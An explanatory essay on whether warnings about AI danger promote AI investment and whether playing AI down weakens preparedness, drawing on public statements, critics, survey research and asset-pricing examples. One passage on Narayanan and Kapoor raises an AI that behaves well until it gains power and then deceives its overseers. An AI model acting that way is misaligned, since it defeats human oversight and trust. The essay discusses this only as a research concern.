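# Warning About AI Without Promoting It: What Is Known About Danger Claims, Investment, Adoption and Vigilance

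## What is claimed about AI warnings and hype

People who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) usually describe it as powerful, which can attract investors and customers as well as encourage caution. People who play AI down may protect the public from sales talk, or may leave the public unprepared for serious damage from AI. Much of the argument over these side effects goes back to one sentence.

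On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The risk of human extinction, or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects, is usually called existential risk. The signatories in the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who all ran frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time. No leader from Meta signed. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reports more than 350 signatories. Many of them, including climate scientists and a constitutional lawyer, had no AI product to sell.

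The Center for AI Safety meant its *Statement on AI Risk* as a warning. According to the preamble, experts found it hard to voice their gravest concerns, and a short text would let them see how many others shared those concerns. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called the statement a "coming out" for some industry leaders.

Others saw the one-sentence statement as an advertisement. Meyer (2023) wrote the same day, in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, that it promoted the technology's power and left the AI companies free to do as they liked. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Popular Science that it was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to someone shouting "hold me back!", though he also thought that most of them meant well.

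Rushkoff's concession matters because a sincere warning can still sell a product, and a parliament can pass a law out of fear even if the warning that frightened it was cynical. Even if we knew what Altman believed in 2023, we would still have to find out what effect the sentence had.

The same two readings appeared again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused frontier labs of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or fear marketing, weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

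### The two claims

The first worry, called here the promotion claim, is that stressing AI's power and danger raises investment in AI and adoption of it. Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch". Quanta Magazine (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a document on the model's training and failures, which contained an alarming story that left out the prompts and interventions of the humans involved. The magazine suggests that a company might make its product sound scarier than it is because no money could buy better advertising.

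Kayser-Bril (2026) makes a related accusation about regulation in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, arguing that AI executives talked about future catastrophe to draw politicians away from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. The evidence is mostly a sequence of events: the open letters of 2023 appeared, then a European Commission president repeated their language and later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. This sequence fits the accusation, but it would look the same if ordinary lobbying had led to the push to weaken the Act. The accusation is about governments, so it could be true even if the warnings sold no subscriptions.

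Hype is promotion that makes a technology seem more capable, or closer to working, than the evidence supports, so a true statement about an impressive system is not hype, even if it helps sell shares. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) also ties hype to misrepresented and inflated capabilities, and *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) adds that it is about the future and fuels speculative investment. Criti-hype is Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that accepts a technology's inflated claims and turns them into warnings. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* reproduces the 2021 passage that introduced the term.

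The opposite worry, the complacency claim, is that playing AI down lowers vigilance. It criticizes deflationary messages, which are statements that AI is less capable, less novel or slower to spread than people commonly say. Casey Newton made an early version of this argument in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, which contrasted critics who think AI is "fake and sucks" with critics who think it is "real and dangerous". Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* is harsher, arguing that if AI is fake, nobody has to do anything except expose the myth, and perhaps not even that, since the bubble will burst on its own. VentureBeat applies a similar argument to companies, describing "AI denial" as a business risk.

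Newton's two camps are a simplification. *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, a reply to Newton, describes the sceptics as a diverse community. Someone who doubts that chatbots will become superintelligent may still want strict rules for existing chatbots.

### From message to behaviour

Each claim assumes that a message affects beliefs about AI's capability and danger, and that these beliefs affect behaviour. The message may be a capability claim (AI can do, or soon will do, something impressive) or a danger claim (AI does or could cause serious harm). A danger claim often contains a capability claim, since an AI would have to be highly capable to end civilisation, for example.

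In the promotion claim, an investor hears that AI could escape human control, concludes that it must be very powerful, and invests if the danger doesn't seem near or large enough to deter them. In the complacency claim, a manager hears that AI is glorified autocomplete, concludes that it is weak and therefore harmless, and skips the security review. Both accounts are plausible, but either could fail at any step.

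Audiences may misunderstand a claim about AI. Morris (2026), in *VET*, points out that some signatories of the 2023 statement may have wanted only to tell policymakers that the risk was above zero, possibly over a very long time. Headlines then implied that extinction might be near. Audiences may also understand a claim but not believe it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a typical manager who uses AI as a search engine and for help with emails. When told that AI will transform everything, such a manager thinks of those emails and wonders why people make so much of it.

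Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whom Transformer interviewed, observed that chief executives say their technology might destroy the world and then build it. This gives listeners another, more specific reason to disbelieve the warnings, because they conclude that the executives don't mean them. A costly signal would help, meaning a statement accompanied by an act that would be a serious sacrifice for someone who did not mean it. Coxon gave up a job, whereas signing the 2023 statement required a company to give up almost nothing.

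Repetition could weaken the message further through warning fatigue, in which people respond less to warnings after earlier ones seemed false or exaggerated. Yet Coxon's post drew 142 million views on X after years of similar warnings. Fortune (2026) compares it with Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 and those of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike from OpenAI in 2024, which met no comparable public backlash, and attributes the difference to anger about data centres. That is a reasonable guess, but AI had also become far more capable by then, and four resignations are too few to separate the two explanations. They do suggest that a warning's effect depends on more than its wording.

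The promotion claim faces a more serious difficulty in the middle of the chain, because customers pay for benefits and people tend to think that risky things are less beneficial. Efendic (2021) repeated an experiment from 2000 and again found a strong negative relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit across three technologies. In the original experiment, raising a hazard's apparent risk lowered its apparent benefit, and the reverse also held. Judgements of AI follow the same pattern. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asked people to rate 71 statements about AI. Perceived risk had a correlation of −0.52 with perceived benefit and −0.80 with overall sentiment, while perceived benefit had a correlation of +0.90 with overall sentiment (0 means no relationship, and −1 or 1 a perfect one). *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts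 and Public* (2024) also found that benefits counted for more than risks in how both experts and the public valued AI.

So a warning that makes AI sound powerful but useless to the listener should not increase sales much. This reasoning applies less to investors, who can profit from a capability that other people will pay for.

Finally, beliefs may not lead to action. The best evidence comes from health research, so it bears on AI only by analogy. *Do interventions containing risk messages increase risk appraisal* pooled studies of messages about diseases and vaccination. The messages raised people's sense of risk by 0.16 standard deviations, which is small. The estimated effect on the intention to get vaccinated was 0.14, with an uncertainty range of −0.07 to 0.35, so the true effect could be zero or larger than the effect on belief. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported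 Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)* cites research finding that about 47% of people who intend to act do not. *Multilevel theorizing in health communication* notes that, across health studies, a stronger sense of risk sometimes goes with more protective behaviour, sometimes with less, and sometimes with no difference.

The chain from a warning to its effects also has to be traced separately for each audience. After Coxon's post, senators from both parties called for limits on AI, while cynics read it as a pitch to future shareholders. Investors, users, governments and rival developers all read the same words, and investment, use, regulation and caution can rise or fall independently.

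### Four kinds of message

Beliefs about how capable AI is are separate from beliefs about how dangerous it is, so a message can express a high or low estimate of each. The sentences in this table are illustrations, not quotations.

| | High capability | Low capability |
|---|---|---|
| High danger | "AI will soon outdo every human expert, and nobody knows how to control it." | Weak but harmful: "This hiring tool can't tell good applicants from bad ones, and it has already turned thousands away." |
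| Low danger | "AI will soon cure most diseases, and its makers have the risks in hand." | "It's fancy autocomplete, and the fad will pass." |

Morris draws a similar grid but replaces danger with a positive or negative attitude to AI. Its four narratives are Doom (powerful and bad), Hype (powerful and good), Denial (weak and bad) and Normalcy, which fits poorly in the remaining cell (weak and good). In Morris's main example of Normalcy, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology. They consider its abilities moderate and expect its effects to take decades.

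The Denial narrative holds that AI does not work and also that firms may adopt it too fast and cause harm. These claims are compatible, though Morris sees a tension between them and the Transformer essay mocks the combination. A system that does not work does harm when people rely on it, and *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) provides a taxonomy of such cases. It argues that deployed AI systems often fail to work, and that policymakers debate the ethics of a system before asking whether it works. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) lists the same kind of harm among the risks of general-purpose AI, and names misunderstood abilities, poor guidance for users and misleading advertising as sources of it.

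"Weak" has to mean weak at a given task. It has become a poor description of AI in general. The magazine N+1 predicted in autumn 2025 that improvement would stall, but according to Transformer, three much stronger models came out within weeks. In June 2026 Morris cited new mathematical results produced by AI, as well as Mythos, a model that Anthropic held back because the model had found so many critical security flaws. Morris also describes today's models as jagged, meaning that they are much better at some tasks than others, in a pattern unlike any person's. The sentences in the top left and top right cells can therefore both apply to the same model, on different tasks.

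### Careful users and prepared institutions

In the complacency claim, "vigilance" covers at least two different things. User vigilance is how carefully people check an AI system's output and limit what they trust it with. Institutional preparedness is what firms and governments do in advance about AI failures and misuse, such as security work, testing and law.

Playing down AI can make people more careful about its mistakes but less prepared for its misuse. Hearing that AI makes mistakes gives a lawyer a reason to look up every case a chatbot cites, while hearing that it is not that powerful gives a hospital's board a reason to postpone spending on defences against AI-assisted hackers. Newton acknowledges in the essay that most people know these systems have flaws and adjust how they use them, but argues that sceptics neglect to plan for a world in which the systems keep improving. As an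 example of harm already under way, Newton quotes Amazon's security chief, who said in a discussion of hackers' use of generative AI that daily hacking attempts against the company had risen from about 100 million to 750 million in six or seven months.

Morris suggests that talk of doom could lead people to overtrust AI by presenting it as extremely effective. If so, a speech about superhuman machines might persuade a minister to fund safety testing but also lead an accountant to stop checking an AI's sums. Morris expects Normalcy to make the public and policymakers complacent about preparing. Neither Newton nor Morris tested these hypotheses.

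### What the research methods can show

Content analysis is the systematic coding of news texts by topic, tone, source or framing. It can show how often newspapers describe AI as dangerous, whom they quote, and whether danger and power appear in the same articles, but not whether readers believed any of it. Macnamara, in *Content analysis*, attributes the method's popularity partly to concern about how media affect attitudes and behaviour, but a count of articles measures neither. The coding also involves judgement. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Content analysis*, Klaus Krippendorff argues in his textbook that texts have no qualities independent of a reader. One coder could file the 2023 statement under warnings and another under promotion, so a good study gives its coders explicit rules and reports how often they agreed.

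An event study compares prices around an announcement with what they would normally have been. Its logic, in the account of MacKinlay (1997), is that rational markets absorb news at once, so that the change in a firm's share price measures what the news did to the firm's value. The researcher first uses an earlier period to estimate how the share usually moves with the market, and then calculates

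abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

where β is the share's usual sensitivity to the market and α its usual return when the market stands still. The abnormal return is thus the part of a share's price change that general market movements do not explain. In the example from EventStudyTools' *Introduction to event studies*, a share rises 5% on a day when the model predicts 1%, and the abnormal return is 4%.

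The hard part is choosing how many days to count. News can leak early and sink in slowly, which favours a long window, but EventStudyTools warns that a long window also lets in other news. Sometimes even one day is too long. On 30 May 2023, the day the Center for AI Safety released its extinction statement, the chipmaker Nvidia reached a market value of a trillion dollars, amid a run of product announcements at a conference in Taiwan. No formula can separate the statement's effect on AI shares that day from the effect of Nvidia's news. OpenAI and Anthropic had no public share price in 2023. A share price also reflects only the net effect of a warning, so if investors come to expect both larger profits and stricter laws, the two may cancel out.

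Ordinary surveys measure what people say they believe and do. They can show that worry about AI has grown, or that worried people use it less, but they don't show why worry and lower use go together. Worry may keep people away from AI, familiarity may calm them, or age or occupation may affect both. People also misreport their own habits, which is a particular problem when researchers want to know how carefully they check a chatbot's answers.

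In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people different messages so that they can attribute differences in the answers to the messages. The setting is less realistic, however, because everyone receives their assigned message with no rival message beside it, and usually answers within minutes.

Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, compared the effects of messages in survey experiments with those of real announcements. In March 2007 they showed randomly chosen Americans the projected date at which the trust fund of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, would run out. In April the programme's trustees issued a real warning with the same key facts, and the researchers surveyed people again. They made a similar comparison for a new citizenship test in 2008. The survey messages increased knowledge and shifted attitudes,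 but the real announcements had no discernible effect on the public as a whole. They did affect people who had probably seen the news coverage, but the effects were smaller than in the experiments and sometimes in the opposite direction.

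## The arguments over talking AI up and playing it down

People who think that warnings sell AI usually also have a view of what AI can do, and so do people who think that playing AI down leaves the public unprepared. Some critics of the industry regard talk of danger as promotion, or as a diversion from harm that AI already does. Their opponents reply that the warnings are sincere and bad for business. People also disagree about playing AI down, which its defenders consider accurate and its critics say leaves people unprepared.

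### Danger talk as promotion or diversion

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, wrote about criti-hype in an essay that *A Guide For Tech Journalism* dates to February 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* presents the idea as a sales trick in which people with something to sell warn that a technology could ruin us all. But the word also covers critics who have nothing to sell and may despise a company, yet spread its forecasts.

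Vinsel's later work is about the drawbacks of this. According to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel complained in 2024 that progressive academics denounce the harms of technology and then study the latest hyped inventions, which cannot be causing those harms because few people use them yet.

Criti-hype by definition repeats inflated claims, so to show that a warning is criti-hype, a critic must first show that what it claims about AI's capabilities is false or exaggerated.

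*The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, begins with a Senate forum in late 2023. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked everyone there for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to machines killing us all, and the answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna consider such numbers fantasy. They call the talk around them a ruse that makes the builders of AI look powerful, "if not godlike", while lawmakers overlook people whom automated systems have already hurt. In January 2020, for example, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his daughters because software had matched his driving licence photo to footage of someone else's theft. Three years later, after a similar match, police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant.

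This rests on an argument about the term "AI", which Bender and Hanna call a marketing term. It covers software that makes decisions, sorts images, recommends films, transcribes speech or generates text, although these kinds of software have little in common. The shared label makes each kind look more intelligent than it would alone, so people impressed by a chatbot are more willing to let other software decide who gets social benefits. If that is right, a warning about superintelligence could help sell a benefits-screening tool that has nothing to do with superintelligence.

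Bender and Hanna still hold their view. In May 2026 they devoted a podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, to criticizing Senator Bernie Sanders's panel on existential risk. Bender also told the BBC that the companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

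By then, "unsubstantiated" was hard to defend, given the new mathematics AI had produced and the security flaws Mythos had found, whatever Anthropic's reasons for holding that model back. *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile reply to the book, also objects to its theory. Bender and Hanna stress that chatbots learn which words tend to follow which, but brains also learn by association, and the reply says they ignore what models gain from later training by trial and reward. None of this helps Williams or Woodruff, because the case for attending to present harms doesn't depend on AI being weak.

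Warnings about AI can promote it by making the company that volunteers them look unusually honest, as well as by inspiring awe. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) likens system cards to the side effects listed in a drug commercial, except that no law requires AI companies to publish system cards. A commentary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes Anthropic's June 2026 statement that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI, and dismisses such announcements as a way to manufacture public trust.

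Kayser-Bril places the diversion argument in a history that begins with tobacco. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence against smoking. They decided to call for more research instead of attacking the findings, and other industries copied them. In Kayser-Bril's account, AI executives were the first to respond by pointing to a bigger danger. Some of them, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, but none of them observed it. Kayser-Bril doubts that they planned this together and thinks it more likely that they saw how well the story worked.

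The comparison with tobacco may count against the accusation. Cigarette makers played down the danger of their products, and so, according to Kayser-Bril, did the nuclear industry, presumably because admitting the danger was bad for business. If AI companies are the exception, either they have found a tactic that no earlier industry did, or some of them believe what they are saying. Survey experiments on the public have not found that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms, though legislators may be different because their time is limited.

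### Warnings as a commercial liability

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips train most large AI models, sounded the most like the cigarette makers in 2026. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026) reports an interview in which he dismissed predictions that AI could soon destroy humanity as irresponsible and unscientific. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) quotes him as putting the chance of doomsday at 0%. Days later he called such predictions "hurtful" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*) and a "distraction" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*). Critics of the industry, whose politics are the opposite of his, also complain that such predictions are a distraction.

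Huang's hostility to warnings about AI counts against the claim that fear helps sell it. Nvidia profits from almost every company that trains a large model, so if warnings brought in customers and investors, Huang would have had reason to welcome them.

Other heads of very large technology firms have mostly sounded like Huang. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, chose "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped in 2018. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in June 2023 that he was not at all worried about the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that rivals people in every area. Tim Cook of Apple, asked about extinction that same month, called for regulation but did not address extinction. Sundar Pichai of Google came closer to a warning, naming loss of control over the technology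 as its downside. At the end of 2024, Musk was the only current head of such a firm who had said outright that AI could end humanity.

These statements are strong evidence against the idea that big technology companies as a group invented extinction talk to sell AI. They are weaker evidence about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose leaders did sign the 2023 statement. Microsoft and Amazon had large, established businesses and little need for dramatic claims. A young lab that must raise billions and recruit scarce researchers has more to gain if people believe its work will determine the future.

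Sam Altman's record fits both readings. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, which is hard to explain as advertising for a product nobody had built. By November 2023, with a very successful product on sale, Altman no longer expected extinction, and a 2024 essay on the "Intelligence Age" didn't mention it. OpenAI also opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, an early attempt at binding safety rules, as did Google and Meta. Altman may have sincerely believed the warning but dropped it because it could hurt the company as investors and regulators paid closer attention, or may have used fear to raise support and stopped when it no longer helped.

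The airline industry offers a precedent for the view that talk of danger drives customers away. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, draws on research by the historian Richard Popp, who found that airlines in the 1930s kept mountains, night flying, large bodies of water and maintenance work out of their advertisements because they might make readers think of a crash. Pan Am departed from this practice in the 1980s by advertising its security amid hijacking and bomb threats. In December 1988 a bomb brought down Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie and killed 270 people. According to the aviation security expert Glen Winn, that disaster persuaded the whole industry to stop using the word "safe".

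Gioino thinks Anthropic is making Pan Am's mistake. One of Anthropic's television advertisements showed a burning house, a crowd being scanned by facial recognition and rows of tombstones, while a voice asked whether AI can be trusted. Altman thought the advertisement was satire. The computer scientist Cal Newport wants the labs to follow something like the airlines' rule. In *Dear AI Companies*, he calls their warnings "doom trolling" and asks them to explain what their tools are good for and to affirm that they have no intention of causing existential damage. But hardly anyone who warns about AI thinks the labs intend to cause such damage.

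Gioino also reports that Amodei's warnings worked well on engineers, safety researchers, corporate buyers and investors, who took them as a sign of diligence. These people build frontier AI and pay for much of it, so a message that reassures them and alienates everyone else might still make money. This weakens the argument that the warnings hurt business. More than three-quarters of Americans told one pollster that they trust AI only rarely or sometimes, which counts against the theory that warnings create public trust, yet use of AI kept climbing. Amodei denies that the warnings soured people and blames the industry's failure to deliver promised benefits such as cures for diseases. We can't tell from polls of this kind whether he is right.

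A nervous passenger can avoid a plane crash by staying at home, but a customer who cancels a chatbot subscription barely improves their own chance of surviving a superintelligence. Even customers who believe the warning therefore have little selfish reason to stop paying.

### Deflation as accuracy

Bender and Hanna think AI is mostly a con. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are also known for playing AI down, but their argument does not require AI to be weak. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but count as normal in their sense because people and institutions shaped their effects.

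Their main argument is that inventing AI methods, building products with them, and changing how people and organisations work are separate stages, and that the last is slow. Methods can improve very fast without speeding up the later stages much. Factory owners gained little from electric power for decades, until they redesigned whole factories around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most of them used it rarely, so it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

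Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes do serious harm. A tool for predicting sepsis, made by the company Epic, did well in the developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures like this to keep adoption slow in high-stakes work.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk. By this it means that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out. For example, early in 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already either on course to hit or not, and more measurements settled which. The paper therefore uses the word to call for research, not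 to suggest that the risk is imaginary.

The least convincing step in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is their claim that a dangerously literal-minded AI would never get near important decisions, because it would first have to prove itself on lesser ones. That works for a system that misbehaves openly, but not nearly as well for one that behaves well until it has power, which is the case that worries many safety researchers. They reply that deception is an engineering problem, that AI also helps to detect it, and that defenders can examine a model's internals. They may be right, but their argument depends on detection keeping up with deception.

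Their policy is not to wait and see. They want what they call resilience, meaning steps taken before any harm occurs so that society can limit it and recover. They recommend:

- more research on AI risks, and transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems
- early warning systems, compulsory reporting of incidents, and protection for whistleblowers
- stronger defences at the points of attack, such as screening orders for materials that could go into a bioweapon
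- competition and open models, so that no single failure affects everyone

They oppose what they call nonproliferation, which includes requiring licences to build powerful models and banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They admit that their fourth recommendation would make a superintelligence harder to contain, if one is possible. They don't think a compromise can resolve that conflict.

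The legal scholar who reviewed Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" for Jotwell admires it but notes that its argument against drastic restrictions does not extend to laws about deepfakes, misinformation, lost jobs or environmental damage from existing AI. A politician who cites the essay against such laws is relying only on its title.

### Deflation as disarmament

Some people in government have used deflationary claims about AI in roughly that way. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes David Sacks, then President Trump's AI czar, saying that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, said that the idea of imminent human-level AI had been a harmful distraction and was now "effectively proven wrong". Both already belonged to a camp that feared overregulation, so these claims may have given them a justification rather than changed their minds,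 though a justification is still useful to people who want to put off preparing.

Casey Newton and Transformer's essay accused people who call AI fake of complacency. Derek Thompson disagrees with the more careful view held by Narayanan and Kapoor, and in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) he recognises that they never called AI boring or unimportant. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's summary of the essay, Thompson accepts that AI's effects on jobs have been slow but thinks its risks set it apart from earlier technologies. He reasons that AI models develop abilities even their developers did not foresee, some of them useful for hacking or biological weapons, and that this could justify the government in keeping a product off the market.

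*AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that the gradual arrival of AI's effects at first does not show that they will resemble those of past technologies. It accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be correct, but because AI is abnormal and the stakes are so high that the West cannot risk slowing its own defences while adversaries speed up their attacks. The two sides therefore disagree at least partly about how urgently to do things they both recommend.

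Narayanan and Kapoor answer Thompson in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They concede that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". The evidence about factories and working hours is therefore no reason to worry less about hackers. Their case on misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on how well society prepares. They do not expect a smooth transition by default, and they name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as badly defended.

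Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Thompson about the remedy. Nuclear controls work, to the extent that they do, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that freely available models are only months behind the best ones. Restrictions would have to become steadily harsher to delay access by more than those months. They recall that American officials once tried to restrict encryption software, which later made online banking possible. Programs that automatically search for security flaws have outperformed people for years, and the internet survived because defenders had them too. They also argue that governments neglect resilience because it needs new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies.

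This is a good answer to the charge that Narayanan and Kapoor advise complacency, but it doesn't show that their readers avoid complacency. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up to the 2025 essay, they say they never meant "nothing to see here" and are not AI sceptics. They concede that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title. They were also puzzled by a surge of interest in their work after the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5, because they had never argued that progress would stall. Some of their new admirers had apparently read the essay as more reassuring than it was.

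In Tech Policy Press' *Taking on the AI Con*, Bender says that a better-educated public improves the chances of sensible policy. That is true if the education is accurate, but a public that has learned to see AI as a con may be no better prepared for its misuse.

### Motive and effect

Much of this debate is about hidden motives. Huang suspects the labs of ulterior motives, Kayser-Bril suspects them of dodging regulation, and an outsider could easily suspect Huang of protecting chip sales. These suspicions are weak evidence because they are so easy to raise. Axios observes that almost every version of the labs' pitch sounds suspicious.

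Motives are also a poor guide to effects. New Lines Magazine's 2023 *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* notes that warnings of a machine apocalypse kept Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, in the news as seers. It adds that they might have fully believed what they said. Bender and Hanna say that some of the people selling AI also seem to believe their own marketing.

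A selfish motive does not make a warning false. A firm that sells fire extinguishers profits from telling you that your wiring is dangerous, and the sensible response is to have someone else look at the wiring. Motive matters when nobody can check the claim, because then we have only the speaker's word. That is a reason to give less weight to both Altman and Huang and more to people with nothing to sell, but not a reason to believe the opposite of what either of them says.

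### Where the positions part

Apart from the accusations of bad faith, there are several disagreements about facts, including how capable AI is. Bender and Hanna's argument depends on most claims about AI's power being false, and that part of it has held up poorly. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument requires only a long delay between a new ability and its effects. They concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves, though they expect obstacles in the outside world to limit even self-improvement.

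The dispute over whether warnings promote AI depends on who buys after hearing them. The airlines' experience suggests that frightened customers stay away, while Gioino's account of Anthropic suggests that investors and corporate clients do not. Both could be true, and the effect of a warning would then depend on whose money matters more to a lab. A company's sales figures can't settle the separate question of whether talk of extinction uses up attention that lawmakers would otherwise give to deepfakes and false arrests.

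Thompson disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how much time a restriction would give defenders to prepare and whether they would use it well. Nobody in this debate has shown how hospital managers or senators respond when they hear that AI is a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor hope these people will start repairing defences, while their critics expect them to relax.

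## What economic theory predicts a warning will do

Economists can predict what should happen if people believe a warning about AI, but not whether people will believe it. An investor who becomes convinced that AI may kill everyone has little financial reason to swap AI shares for other shares, because both would be worthless after human extinction.

### Extinction and the choice between assets

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, express this as a formula. In standard theory, an asset's price today is a weighted average of its possible future payoffs. A payoff gets more weight if it is more likely, and if people will badly need the money when it comes. Economists call this second weight the stochastic discount factor, written M. M is high in a slump, low in a boom, and zero if everyone is dead.

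For two assets, A and B, that pay out on the same date,

price of A ÷ price of B = E[M × A] ÷ E[M × B] = E[M × A | M > 0] ÷ E[M × B | M > 0]

where E is an average weighted by probability and the upright bar means "counting only the cases in which". Each price equals the probability that M is above zero, multiplied by an average over those cases alone. Both prices contain that probability, so it cancels. The ratio therefore depends only on what people believe about futures in which money still has value. M would also be zero in a world so rich that nobody lacked anything, so a higher chance of paradise would leave the ratio alone too.

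To see what this means for a warning, suppose that an AI company's share will pay 300 if AI transforms the economy and 50 if it disappoints, while a broad share index will pay 100 in either case. Both investments are worthless after extinction. The example ignores discounting and risk aversion to keep the arithmetic simple, so M is 1 whenever people are alive.

| What investors believe | AI transforms the economy | AI disappoints | Extinction | Price of AI share | Price of index | Ratio |
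|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 99.5 | 99 | 1.01 |
| AI is more powerful and more dangerous | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 145 | 90 | 1.61 |
| The same, but regulation caps the share's payoff at 100 in 0.25 of the 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 95 | 90 | 1.06 |
| AI is more dangerous, and the other two outcomes shrink in proportion | 0.182 | 0.718 | 0.10 | 90.5 | 90 | 1.01 |
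| AI is more dangerous, and extinction replaces success | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 72.5 | 90 | 0.81 |

In the second row, the risk of extinction is ten times higher, yet the AI share has gained 46% while the index has lost 9%. The capability claim in the warning causes all of this gain, because it raises the chance that AI transforms the economy from 20% to 44% among the futures that people survive. The fourth row removes the capability claim, and the ratio returns to its starting value. Regulation reverses almost all of the gain because it reduces payoffs that investors would be alive to receive.

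The promotion claim holds in this example, but only under assumptions that could easily be wrong. The biggest is that the warning doubles the odds of a transformed economy. That number doesn't come from asset-pricing theory, and investors who already expected a transformation, or who think the speaker is bluffing, would not change their odds. The last row uses a different assumption, which many people who warn about AI would consider more realistic. An AI that could kill everyone is probably very capable, so a higher risk of extinction mainly reduces the chance of futures in which AI would have succeeded, and the AI share then falls relative to the index.

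A risk of extinction also reduces the value of distant payments more than near ones. If extinction has a 2% chance of happening each year, a payment due in five years loses about 10% of its value and one due in twenty years loses about 33%. Investors in AI companies are mostly waiting for distant profits, so the risk should reduce the value of AI shares more than that of an index full of banks and supermarkets.

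The cancellation also fails for disasters that people survive. M is then high because the survivors are poor, so investors care a great deal about which assets still pay. A warning about a ruinous AI-assisted cyberattack could hurt AI shares more than a warning about extinction if investors expect courts and governments to take action against the AI companies.

### Insurance against being replaced

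If investors dislike risk, another kind of danger claim can raise the price of AI shares. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a household that may lose much of its income to a sudden leap in AI. The household would like to own part of the AI that replaces that income, but founders and early backers hold most of it and are not selling. Publicly traded AI shares are the best insurance the household can get, so it pays extra for them.

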